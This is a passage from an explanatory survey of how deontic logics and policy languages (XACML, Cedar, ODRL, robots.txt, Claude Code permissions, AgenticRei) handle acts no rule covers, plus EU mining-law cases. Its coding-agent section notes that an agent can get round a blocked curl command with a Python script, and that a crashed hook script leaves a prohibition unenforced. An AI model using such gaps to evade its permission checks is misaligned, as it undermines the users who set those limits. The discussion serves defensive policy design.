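| Weakly permitted to stay out | No | **Yes** |
| Must keep the siren off | No | **Yes** |
| Must radio the park keeper | No | **Yes** |

The two semantics also differ on the siren. The duty to use it depends on the duty to enter, which is in dispute. Under grounded semantics, the dispute spreads to the siren, so the program reaches no conclusion about it either. The new semantics stops the dispute from spreading, so the duty to keep the siren off holds. Governatori and Rotolo note that legal reasoning sometimes supports one approach and sometimes the other.

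They proved that the procedure gives a single result for every theory, never accepts both an argument and one that attacks it, and accepts everything that grounded semantics accepts. They expect it to match defeasible deontic logic, but have not proved this. In the ambulance case, the procedure again concludes that both options are permitted, so a designer still needs to record that the permission came from a conflict.

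Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, reject the cautious approach, arguing that it excludes viable obligations too early. They use a "credulous" logic, in which a conclusion follows if it belongs to at least one acceptable set of conclusions. In the park example, this logic would keep both duties instead of cancelling them, which describes the ambulance's problem more accurately. But it would not determine which duty the driver should fulfil.

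### Weak permission in a criminal trial

Governatori and Rotolo's *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure* gives an example of weak permission from Italian law, which punishes a public officer who intentionally signs a forged document. An officer who signs one without knowing that it is forged falls outside the prohibition, so her act is weakly permitted. Because criminal codes and precedents do not clearly establish which acts are weakly permitted, the paper makes the judge, rather than the person who acted, responsible for deciding this in a criminal trial.

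They model the trial as a game in which the prosecution and the defence take turns. Both sides know the undisputed facts, but each also has rules that the other does not know. A rule becomes common knowledge when one side uses it. The prosecution has to establish that the defendant did the act and that the law forbids it.

What the prosecution reveals can decide the case. The original example is abstract, but it can be retold as a theft from a gallery. A guard saw the defendant take a painting at noon. The prosecution also has an analyst who can infer from the defendant's phone data that she was in the gallery then. If the prosecution relies on the guard alone, it wins. If it also uses the analyst, the defence can reply that all visitors at noon were on a guided tour, and that a camera shows the tour never entered the room with the painting. The defence could not argue this earlier because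 nothing it knew placed her in the gallery.

Governatori and Rotolo's formal definition makes an act weakly permitted only if the rules known at the end of the dialogue refute the prohibition. The officer who unknowingly signed a forged document meets this test. The gallery visitor does not. The court acquits her because it cannot establish that she took the painting, but taking it is still forbidden. Their looser initial description, which makes the act weakly permitted whenever the defence succeeds, would wrongly count taking the painting as weakly permitted.

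The result also depends on the standard of proof. If the prosecution can prove a prohibition beyond reasonable doubt, it can also prove it by the lower standard of preponderance of the evidence, but the reverse does not hold. The same act can therefore be weakly permitted under the higher standard and forbidden under the lower one. Governatori and Rotolo do not define weak permission for even lower standards, such as a scintilla of evidence, because these can support both a duty to act and a duty not to act.

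Proof beyond reasonable doubt has been matched to grounded semantics, even though grounded semantics cannot derive weak permissions under conflict. This is consistent with Governatori's theorem because the theorem concerns weak permissions that are themselves conclusions of arguments and can trigger further norms, while the judge only has to check at the end that the prohibition has failed.

In this model, the party that searches for a prohibition wants to find one. When an agent checks its own plan, no opponent does the searching, and the agent's goal gives it a reason to stop early. A designer could have a second program act as the prosecution and look for a norm against the plan before the agent carries it out.

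## How is the default written as a rule, and what changes when it is reversed?

Defeasible deontic logic builds the permissive default into its definition of weak permission, so a designer who wants the opposite default has to change the logic. Other systems write the default as a separate rule, which a programmer can delete or reverse without changing the norms.

### One line for each default

The program below covers three acts from the delivery robot's list. The norms permit driving on the pavement, forbid opening a parcel and do not mention photographing the doorstep.

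```
act(pavement).  act(open_parcel).  act(photograph).
permitted(pavement).
forbidden(open_parcel).
```

Each closure takes one more line. The sign `:-` means "if", X stands for any act, and `not` is negation as failure, so `not forbidden(X)` holds when the program cannot prove that X is forbidden.

```
permitted(X) :- act(X), not forbidden(X).    % permissive closure
forbidden(X) :- act(X), not permitted(X).    % prohibitive closure
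```

With the first line, the program concludes that the photograph is permitted, and with the second, that it is forbidden. The answers about the pavement and the parcel stay the same. The choice of line also affects how soon people notice a programmer's mistake. If the norm about parcels is misspelled, the permissive line allows the robot to open them, perhaps for months before anyone notices, whereas if the permission to use the pavement is misspelled, the prohibitive line keeps the robot indoors, which somebody soon notices.

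Two departments that merge their rulebooks could end up with both lines in one program. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, a solver looks for stable models, which are sets of conclusions that reproduce themselves. The solver assumes a set, uses the assumption to decide every `not`, and checks whether the rules then produce exactly that set. There are four possible assumptions about the photograph:

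| Assumption | What the two lines produce | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted | Permitted | Yes |
| Only forbidden | Forbidden | Yes |
| Neither | Both | No |
| Both | Neither | No |

The program therefore has two stable models, one for each answer, and no rule for preferring either. A solver that reports only what holds in every model gives no answer about the photograph, while one that stops at the first model it finds gives an answer that depends on its search order. The robot's full list had four unmentioned acts, each with two possible answers, so a program covering all four would have sixteen models.

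Both defaults can work in one program if each applies to different acts:

```
forbidden(X) :- act(X), sensitive(X), not permitted(X).
permitted(X) :- act(X), not sensitive(X), not forbidden(X).
```

This version has a single stable model. But it applies the permissive default to any act that nobody has labelled sensitive, including acts nobody thought of, so the programmer has still chosen one default for unforeseen acts. The permissive line should use a different word, such as `allowed`, to keep strong and weak permission separate.

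### When Karli changes her mind

These one-line closures do not help when a permission and a prohibition cover the same act. Olson and colleagues wrote rules for that problem and then added two versions of a closure, one for each default.

The agent treats each norm record as evidence of what the speaker believes. If Karli tells the agent not to share her medical records, it infers that she does not want her mother to see her prescriptions. This is an estimate, since Karli may not mind her mother knowing but never have said so. Under these rules, both obligatory and optional acts count as permitted.

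A norm is active if the current facts imply its context. It covers an act if the description of the act implies the behaviour the norm describes. For example, telling Karli's husband about a prescription implies sharing a medical record, if the agent knows prescriptions are medical records.

Under prohibitive closure, an act is permissible if Karli has stated an active permission that covers it and no active prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition can defeat it in two ways:

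- The prohibition came later and covers everything the permission covers. The permission then lapses completely.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers. It then makes an exception to the permission, whichever came first.

A permission therefore survives only against an earlier prohibition that is at least as broad.

Under permissive closure, the agent looks for prohibitions instead. An act is impermissible if an active prohibition covers it and no permission defeats that prohibition. A permission defeats a prohibition only if it comes later and falls entirely within the prohibition's scope.

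Olson and colleagues' wording of this last exception does not require the later permission to cover the act in question. Read literally, the exception would let Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions lift her whole earlier ban on sharing medical records, and the agent could send them to her employer. The intended rule must require this coverage, and the table below assumes that it does.

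| Karli's instructions, in order | Act | Prohibitive closure | Permissive closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't share medical records; may tell husband prescriptions | Tell husband her prescriptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same | Tell employer her prescriptions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same | Tell employer her shoe size | **Forbidden** | **Allowed** |
| Must tell children her health conditions; don't share medical records | Tell children her health conditions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
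| May share medical records; don't tell husband prescriptions | Tell husband her prescriptions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same | Tell a doctor her prescriptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| May share medical records; don't upset husband | Tell husband a test result that upsets him | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two versions give different answers only for the shoe size, which Karli never mentioned. Both favour prohibitions, because a broad prohibition cancels an earlier narrow permission, while a broad permission leaves an earlier narrow prohibition in place. This is why, in the fourth row, the agent stops telling Karli's children about her health. She may have meant this, or she may have forgotten about the children when she spoke, and a human assistant would probably ask her.

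Each row involves only one permission and one prohibition. With two of each, reversing the default can also change the answer for an act that Karli did mention. Suppose she gives four instructions:

1. Don't share my medical records.
2. You may share my prescriptions.
3. Don't email my husband.
4. You may email my husband on Fridays.

On a Friday, the agent considers emailing her husband a prescription. Prohibitive closure requires a single permission that neither ban overrides. The ban on sharing records does not override the permission to share prescriptions, but the ban on emailing her husband does. The ban on emailing her husband does not override the permission to email on Fridays, but the ban on sharing records does. Neither permission meets the requirement, so the email is forbidden.

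Permissive closure requires only that each ban be defeated by some permission. The second instruction defeats the first and the fourth defeats the third, so the email is allowed. This seems closer to what Karli meant, because she had relaxed both bans herself. Olson and colleagues write that their theorems hold under both closures, except when no norms exist. The example is compatible with their theorems about conflicts, which each concern one permission and one prohibition, but it shows that the two closures are not equivalent when there are more norms.

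### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues tested the prohibitive version in SocialBot, a chatbot available through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic subjects they like, and who it may share this with. When one user asks what another likes, SocialBot looks up the answer and then tries to prove that the second user would permit it to reply. If it finds no proof, it tells the first user that it can't say.

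The test used 1,536 synthetic dialogues, each with two statements of preference, two norms and a question from a second user. The researchers had labelled the correct replies by hand. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is that SocialBot can't say. The permission about juice is not limited to Socrates, but the prohibition is, so the prohibition is an exception to the permission. Permissive closure would lead to the same reply in this case.

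SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. The researchers compared this with choosing at random among five possible replies, which would have less than a 1 in 10^1000 chance of getting every answer right. A comparison with another method of resolving conflicts, or with a language model, would have been more informative, since there was little reason to expect a program that follows rules to answer at random.

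The result shows that the program applies its rules correctly to short, simply worded dialogues. The test covered only one kind of act, sharing preferences, and only prohibitive closure, so it doesn't show how the permissive version works in practice. Each dialogue had two norms, so a case like the Friday email could not arise. Since the researchers wrote the labels, the test also doesn't show whether users would agree with how the agent interprets a change of mind.

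### Permission bases

*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, by Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, studies agents that may act only if their designer has permitted the act, directly or by implication. Under this prohibitive default, if the designer's permissions imply little, the agent may do hardly anything beyond what the designer spelled out.

The designer writes a finite list of explicit allowances, the permission base. In their case study, a mobile robot approaches a junction with two allowances:

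- If the light is green, the robot crosses.
- If the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right, the robot crosses.

The theory compares possible states of the world by the allowances they satisfy. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance the other does, and better if it also satisfies one the other doesn't. If each satisfies an allowance the other doesn't, neither is better. An act is permitted under a condition if it happens in at least one of the best states in which the condition holds.

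Suppose the light is green and no vehicle is coming from the right. The robot satisfies both allowances if it crosses and neither if it waits. Crossing therefore happens in the best states and is permitted. At a red light, the conditions of both allowances are false, so both are satisfied whatever the robot does, and they give no reason to prefer either crossing or waiting.

| What the robot knows | Does permission to cross follow? |
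|---|---|
| The light is green | Yes |
| The light is red | No |
| The light is flashing orange | No |
| The light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right | Yes |

A flashing orange light alone does not permit crossing because the second allowance also requires the robot to check the right side. The positive answers depend on the extra assumption that crossing is physically possible when the light is green and the right side is clear.

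The framework has three kinds of permission. An explicit permission appears in the list word for word, so a logically equivalent sentence doesn't count. An implicit permission follows from the list. A tacit permission exists whenever no prohibition can be derived, and a prohibition can be derived only if permission to refrain follows from the list and permission to act does not.

By this definition, the robot has tacit permission to cross at a red light. The two allowances give it permission neither to cross nor to wait, so the theory does not derive a prohibition on crossing. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on tacit permission alone, as this case illustrates. If the designer added an allowance to wait at red lights, and waiting was possible, crossing would become prohibited.

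A green light produces the opposite problem. The list implies permission to cross but not permission to wait, so the robot is obliged to cross. Ciabattoni and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with abstract letters, where a single permission creates an obligation that disappears once the list also permits the opposite. A designer who wants crossing to be optional therefore has to permit waiting too, which is the difficulty von Wright found with prohibitive closure.

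The reasoning can also take a lot of computation. Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that if every state has the same permission base, checking whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, but the known methods may take exponential time. Without explicit allowances, the problem is co-NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. The allowances make it harder because they let a short formula describe a situation that takes exponentially many states to represent. Reasoning in defeasible deontic logic takes only linear time, but its rules cannot contain "or", which the second allowance uses.

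Ciabattoni and colleagues automate the reasoning by translating each question into a Boolean formula that existing solvers can process. Two permissions at a junction should cause no trouble, but for a large rulebook, a designer might have to compute the answers before the robot sets out.

### A policy language without a closing rule

The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008, sets no default for cases a policy does not cover. Whoever applies the policy decides how to treat them. Inclezan (2023) restates AOPL's definitions in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*.

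An AOPL policy contains statements such as `permitted(e) if cond` and `¬permitted(e) if cond`, where `e` is a basic act and `cond` is a condition. The second is an explicit prohibition, unlike `not permitted(e)`, which means only that the program failed to prove a permission. A policy can therefore leave an act neither permitted nor prohibited. Adding "normally" makes a statement defeasible, and a `prefer` statement ranks two defeasible statements.

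Gelfond and Lobo graded what an agent does in a given state by what the policy entails, meaning what is true in every answer set (another name for a stable model):

- **Strongly compliant:** the policy entails `permitted(e)` for every basic act e that the agent performs.
- **Weakly compliant:** the policy does not entail `¬permitted(e)` for any of them.
- **Non-compliant:** the policy entails `¬permitted(e)` for every one of them.

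Prohibitive closure lets an agent do only what is strongly compliant, and permissive closure lets it do anything weakly compliant. A company could apply prohibitive closure to its robots and permissive closure to its staff without rewriting the policy. However, an agent that does a permitted act and a forbidden one at the same time fits none of the three grades. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, fix this by making one forbidden act enough for non-compliance. They also reserve "weakly compliant" for acts that the policy leaves unclear, whereas Gelfond and Lobo's definition normally includes the strongly compliant ones.

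Gelfond and Lobo give the example of a military policy under which an officer may not command a mission he authorised, but a colonel may. If both statements are strict, a colonel who authorised a mission is both permitted and forbidden to command it, and the program has no answer set. If both are defeasible and the permission outranks the prohibition, he may command it.

If both are defeasible and neither outranks the other, the program has two answer sets, like the program with both closures. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, regard such ambiguity as a sign that the policy is flawed. Under the original definition, the colonel's command would be weakly compliant, since the prohibition is not in every answer set. The conflict in the policy would then look the same as silence, as it did for the ambulance at the park.

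Inclezan therefore designed a framework that identifies which problem a policy has. For a contradiction or an ambiguity, it shows the policy author the statements responsible in ordinary English. When the policy is silent about an act, it shows whether there is no rule about the act or there are rules whose conditions are not met. The author may have overlooked an act that has no rule, whereas the conditions in existing rules could be deliberate limits.

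### Planning with grades of compliance

Gelfond and Lobo designed their grades for an observer who judges acts after they happen. Meyer and Inclezan adapted them for an agent that plans its own acts. Whoever controls the agent can tell it to prefer plans that are certainly compliant and to accept plans whose compliance is unclear if there are no others. Neither closure allows this, because each gives an unmentioned act a fixed status.

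Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, compare four plans for getting an agent from room 1 to room 3.

| Route to room 3 | Steps | Status of the least compliant step |
|---|---|---|
| Through rooms 4, 5 and 6 | 4 | Explicitly permitted |
| Through rooms 4, 5 and 2 | 4 | Unmentioned |
| Through room 2 | 2 | Unmentioned |
| Through rooms 2, 5 and 6 | 4 | Forbidden |

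An agent in "paranoid" mode accepts only plans in which every step is explicitly permitted, so it takes the first route. An agent that puts speed before explicit permission, as in a rescue, goes through room 2 and saves two steps. An agent in "cautious" mode never includes a forbidden step and tries to include as many explicitly permitted steps as possible, so it also takes the first route. But if the door to room 4 were jammed, the paranoid agent would have none of these plans left, while the cautious one would go through room 2.

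A paranoid agent can also get stuck because, in AOPL, an obligation to do something does not imply permission to do it. If a policy obliges the agent to leave a burning room but does not explicitly permit it to leave, the agent has no acceptable plan, since staying would violate the obligation. Meyer and Inclezan exclude policies that both oblige and forbid the same act, but this does not supply the missing permission. Olson and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent counts every obligation as a permission.

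Sometimes an agent can reach an important goal only by breaking a norm. Tummala and Inclezan let policy authors attach penalty points to obligations and prohibitions, so that the agent can choose the least serious violation. In their traffic example, rolling past a stop sign adds two points and driving 20 miles per hour over the limit adds three. An act that the policy does not mention carries no penalty, so the scoring treats it as permitted by default.

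*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses such penalties in a program that draws up rosters for nurses. If someone asks why the program made an assignment, it works out which penalties the alternative would have incurred. Eighteen of its twenty policies record nurses' preferences. One nurse, Zelda, prefers day shifts and wants her days off to start on Saturday, and she gets both all month. Her colleague Howard is assigned a mix of early mornings, evenings and nights. He may like day shifts as much as Zelda does, but nobody entered his preferences, so overriding them carries no penalty.

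## What do policy languages in use do when no rule applies?

In AOPL, whoever applies a policy decides how to treat an act that the policy does not mention. Most formats that companies use to control software have a built-in default, but the default differs between formats. The formats also differ in what happens when a permission and a prohibition both match a request, and when the software can't evaluate a rule because a fact is missing or the rule is faulty.

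Suppose a research agent asks to fetch a page from a company's website. There may be no rule about such requests. There may be two rules of equal scope, one permitting the agent to fetch pages from the site and the other forbidding it. Or both rules may exist, but the software can't evaluate the prohibition.

### Four answers in XACML

XACML is a long-established standard for deciding who may use which data or service. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a decision point compares the request with the policies and sends its answer to a separate enforcement point, which controls access to the data. The answer is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no policy matches the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents a decision. XACML therefore gives programmers the distinction between "no norm found" and "permitted" that they need when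 encoding law.

An enforcement point can only grant or refuse access, so it has to convert the last two answers into one or the other. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point:

- A deny-biased one grants access only if the answer is Permit.
- A permit-biased one refuses access only if the answer is Deny.
- A base one follows Permit and Deny, but its behaviour after the other two answers is undefined.

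The same policy can therefore be prohibitive on one server and permissive on another. OASIS recommends adding a policy that returns Deny wherever the answer would otherwise be NotApplicable. It also warns that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, which is risky because the same web address can be written in several ways. If a rule forbids `/private` and someone requests the equivalent address `/%70rivate`, a simple comparison finds no match and the server sends the page. OASIS considers treating NotApplicable as Permit potentially safe only in a closed environment, where every application writes its requests exactly as the policies expect.

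The same advisory passage states that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. This is true only of deny-biased enforcement points, and the binding definitions allow all three kinds.

When several rules match, XACML applies the combining algorithm the policy's author chose. The table shows what four of these algorithms return for the research agent.

| Combining algorithm | No rule matches | Both rules match | Prohibition fails to evaluate |
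|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit is a prohibitive closure, but it permits a request when a permission and a prohibition both apply. A policy author who wants to deny unmentioned requests and have prohibitions override permissions can nest deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit. This combination denies the research agent's request in all three situations. Another algorithm, first-applicable, uses the first rule in the list that applies, so moving a rule can change the answer.

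XACML treats a missing fact as an empty value rather than an error unless the policy author has marked it as required, and a rule that depends on that fact usually doesn't match. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the system holding credit records is offline, the exception may not apply, and a bad debtor could get access. Marking the fact as required makes the result Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point then refuses access.

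OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) keeps the four answers. It separates the model from XML so that the model can also be written in formats such as JSON.

### Cedar denies by default but skips broken rules

Cedar, a newer language developed at Amazon, does not let policy writers choose a combining algorithm. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies a request if any `forbid` policy matches, allows it if a `permit` policy matches and no `forbid` policy does, and denies it if no policy matches. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the order of the policies makes no difference. The designers chose these rules partly for readability. A reader can understand a `permit` policy from its text alone, and a `forbid` policy keeps its effect whatever permissions others add later.

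The exception to this caution is that Cedar skips any policy that produces an error and decides on the basis of the rest. In an example from the documentation, one policy permits Jane to do anything with one of Kevin's photos, and another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag, so Cedar denies Jane's request to view it. But if the photo's record had no field for tags, the prohibition would produce an error, Cedar would skip it, and Jane could view the photo.

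Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error. They rejected this because an application running well on 100 policies could start refusing every request once somebody added a faulty 101st. Cedar reports errors with its decision, so an application can still refuse the request. If the request comes from an agent with access to sensitive tools, the application probably should refuse it, at least when the faulty policy is a prohibition. Policy authors can also find many problems in advance. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates policies into logical formulas, which a solver can analyse.

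Amazon also uses Cedar to control the tools that AI agents call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The corresponding policy, however, only permits amounts below 500. Because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, a refund of exactly $500 would fail, and John would notice the mistake the first time it affected him.

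Exceptions to prohibitions take more work in Cedar than in defeasible deontic logic, where a lender's licence simply outranked the ban on lending. Cedar has no ranking, so the author has to write the exception into the ban:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"lend", resource)
unless { principal.licensed };

permit (principal, action == Action::"lend", resource)
when { principal.licensed };
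```

The second policy is necessary because, as AWS points out, an `unless` clause only stops a prohibition from applying and does not grant permission. Deleting the first policy would change nothing unless some other policy permitted lending more broadly.

Broad permissions also weaken default deny. The line `permit (principal, action, resource);` permits everyone to do everything, so only `forbid` policies can then restrict anyone. A designer who permits an agent to use "any tool on this server" does the same on a smaller scale, because the permission also covers tools added later.

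### ODRL and its changing default

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes what people may do with content such as films, datasets and documents. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines permissions, prohibitions and duties, and lets a policy author attach a duty, such as a payment, to a permission.

In an earlier version of the model, W3C wrote that "any use not explicitly permitted is prohibited by default". A W3C group is now drafting semantics in which the default is an optional setting for whoever runs the evaluator, the program that applies the policies. In a presentation of this work, Fornara (2026) describes an open setting, which permits anything the policy does not prohibit, and a closed one.

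W3C's draft does not yet use this setting consistently. When an agent requests access, the evaluator denies the request if no active permission covers it, so the open setting would have no effect. When the evaluator monitors acts that have already happened, it reports a violation of a prohibition only if an active prohibition covers the act. An agent that asked to copy an unmentioned file would therefore be refused, but copying it without asking would violate no prohibition.

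If a permission and a prohibition conflict, the policy's `conflict` property determines the outcome. Under W3C (2016), it can be set so that permissions win, prohibitions win, or the policy is invalid. Invalidity is the default, so two contradictory rules can void a whole policy, including the rules that don't conflict. The research agent would then again have no rule about its request.

### Robots.txt and the permissive web

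Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to avoid. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, specified the format in RFC 9309 in 2022. The default is permissive, so a crawler may fetch any page that no rule covers. Rules come in groups addressed to named crawlers or to all others. If no group names a crawler and there is no group for all others, that crawler may fetch every page.

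When two robots.txt rules match a URL, the one with the longer path applies, so `Disallow: /reports/` makes an exception to `Allow: /`. If the paths are equally long, the crawler should follow the permission, whereas in Cedar the prohibition takes precedence.

Under this format, a crawler that finds an unreadable line must still use the others. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server returns an error, the crawler must assume, at least at first, that the whole site is off limits. A missing file suggests that the owner never wrote any rules, whereas after a server error there may be rules that the crawler cannot see.

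RFC 9309 also states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler that ignores them can still fetch a disallowed page unless the site blocks it by other means.

### Coding agents that ask

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, add a third answer, which is to ask the user. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can put actions on lists called `allow`, `ask` and `deny`. The program checks `deny` first, then `ask`, then `allow`, and uses the first match. If no list mentions an action, the usual setting lets the agent read files in the project but makes it ask before it edits a file, fetches a web page or runs most commands.

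The user can change this default for a session without editing the lists. One mode refuses everything that would otherwise lead to a question, which suits an agent that runs overnight. Another lets the agent proceed without asking, although the `deny` list still applies.

Other coding agents work differently. OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest matching rule. OpenCode, an open-source agent, permits most actions by default and applies the last matching rule. A developer who copies a list of rules from one agent to another may therefore get different results.

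Claude Code can also run a script before each action. The script can block the action by returning a particular exit code, but if it crashes with a different code, Claude Code reports the error and continues with its usual checks. A prohibition that exists only in the script is then not enforced.

Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness as lists of forbidden web addresses. A rule against the download program `curl` does not cover a short Python script that downloads the same file. The user at least sees the script before it runs if the default is to ask, but if the default is to allow, the agent can get around the rule unnoticed.

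### One request in five formats

The table shows how each format handles the research agent's request. The XACML results are for the deny-overrides algorithm. In the last column, the fault affects only the prohibition. In robots.txt the fault is an unreadable line, and in Claude Code it is a crashed script.

| Format | No rule matches | Both rules match | Prohibition fails to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
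| XACML | Enforcement point decides | Denied | Enforcement point decides |
| Cedar | Denied | Denied | **Allowed** |
| ODRL | Evaluator's setting decides | Policy void, unless it sets a priority | No general rule |
| robots.txt | Allowed | Allowed | **Allowed** |
| Claude Code | User decides | Denied | **Allowed** |

Cedar and robots.txt have opposite defaults, yet both allow the request when the prohibition fails. A default only decides cases that no working rule covers, and here the permission still covers the request. Default deny therefore protects against forgotten prohibitions and unknown acts, but not against a broken exception to a broad permission. To protect against broken exceptions too, designers have to specify separately what happens after an error.

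### AgenticRei

AgenticRei, a prototype from June 2026, sets the default and the priorities between rules explicitly. It builds on Rei, an older policy language based on deontic logic. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AgenticRei checks the actions of agents that run on language models. It intercepts each tool call or message to another agent, reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, and queries a logic engine. The engine returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, and the language model has no part in the decision.

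Each policy has a field for its default behaviour. All five example policies set it to `ExplicitPermImplicitProh`, which prohibits anything not explicitly permitted. The engine also returns DEFAULT-DENY after any internal failure, such as a timeout, and counts a missing rule as a failure, so it would refuse the research agent's request in either case. The examples don't show whether a permissive setting would work, since a missing rule leads to a refusal anyway.

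Unlike Cedar, AgenticRei lets a policy author rank a particular permission above a particular prohibition. In one example, an organisation prohibits agents from exporting regulated datasets, but an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority may export them. A separate record gives the permission priority, much like the ranking in defeasible deontic logic. A higher authority can control who may change that record.

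A prohibition can also cover a whole class of things. One policy forbids agents to read protected health information, and a separate file specifies which record types belong to that class. If somebody adds genetic test results to the class, the prohibition covers them without any change to the policy. Joshi and colleagues object that, in other languages, a record type missing from the list stays unprotected until a person notices. The same can happen here with a type missing from the class.

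This prohibition also has no practical effect in the printed policy. The policy does not permit agents to read anything, so the default already blocks health records. The prohibition would matter if another policy let agents read all customer files. The payments example has a more serious problem. It is meant to block only large payments made without approval, but as printed it permits payments only with treasury approval, so the default would also block small payments without that approval.

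### Does XACML cover only permission and prohibition?

AgenticRei can attach a duty to a permission. For example, a policy can allow an agent to install software on a company's computers but require it to then notify the chief information security officer. Joshi and colleagues claim that XACML, Cedar and Rego (another widely used policy language) "address only the permit/prohibit subset of this governance structure". They write that they know of no engine in production that attaches duties to permissions.

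The claim is wrong as stated for XACML, whose rules can attach an obligation to a Permit answer, such as writing a log entry. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a company that sells agent software, lists obligations as part of XACML's scope. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge them in their discussion of related work, where they make a narrower claim that is much easier to defend. They say that XACML does not track an obligation through to fulfilment, settles conflicts with one algorithm per set of policies instead of a priority between two named rules, and cannot reason about classes of things.

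XACML is stricter in one respect, because its enforcement point may grant access only if it can interpret and carry out the obligation, and will do so. AgenticRei lets the agent install the software and adds the duty to the result. If the agent does not notify the officer in time, the program raises an alarm, but by then the software is already installed. XACML's approach is safer for duties that software can carry out immediately, such as logging. But no enforcement point can check beforehand whether a report due within 15 days, as in the payments example, will be made, so AgenticRei's deadline tracking is useful there.

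The reported speed is good, with each decision taking less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine and the logic engine needing less than one of them. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and do not report how the speed changes with thousands of rules or many agents at once. The examples show what the language can express, but not yet how well it would protect a company. Joshi and colleagues did not measure how often the program misclassifies an action before checking it, test the system against attacks, or compare it with Cedar or XACML on the same tasks. The prototype simulates credentials by matching the issuer's name, without verifying signatures, and work to connect it to commercial agent software is still under way.

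### When a missing line changes the law

European copyright law can give legal force to a line in robots.txt, which has none of its own. Copyright reserves copying to the rightholder, and a crawler copies every page it collects. Article 4 of EU Directive 2019/790 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate permission for scientific research, which a reservation cannot withdraw.

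In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, a simplified version looks like this:

- r₁: ⇒O ¬Copy
- r₂: Mining, LawfulAccess ⇒P Copy
- r₃: Mining, Reserved ⇒O ¬Copy
- r₄: Research, Mining, LawfulAccess ⇒P Copy
- r₂ > r₁, r₃ > r₂, r₄ > r₁, r₄ > r₃

If a website contains no reservation, r₂ gives the crawler's operator a strong permission to copy the site's pages for mining. This permission comes from the statute, even if the website's owner never thought about mining. If there is a reservation, r₃ restores the prohibition, except for research under r₄. The result depends on whether `Reserved` is true, and courts have had to decide what makes it true.

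In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his photos while building a dataset for training AI. The photo came from an agency's website whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. In 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It suggested, without deciding the point, that ordinary language might count as machine-readable because modern AI can understand it. The higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025, but held that the terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photo. The same terms might therefore count as a reservation of rights for a crawler that reads them today.

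In 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam considered robots.txt in a case that the publisher DPG Media and others brought against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. The publishers' files excluded several AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. The court did not accept this as a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome. A list of forbidden crawlers omits those its author has not heard of. The robots.txt format allows any crawler that a file does not exclude, and the ruling gave that default legal effect in this case.

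The permission also has limits that no signal encodes. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. The court held that the mining exception did not cover storing the lyrics in a model in this form. A crawler's operator may therefore have permission to copy a page for analysis but not for every later use of the copy.

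The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. Providers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to following robots.txt. Following robots.txt is now part of how these signatories comply with the law, even though the format's specification states that it is not a form of access authorisation.

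### Signals with three values

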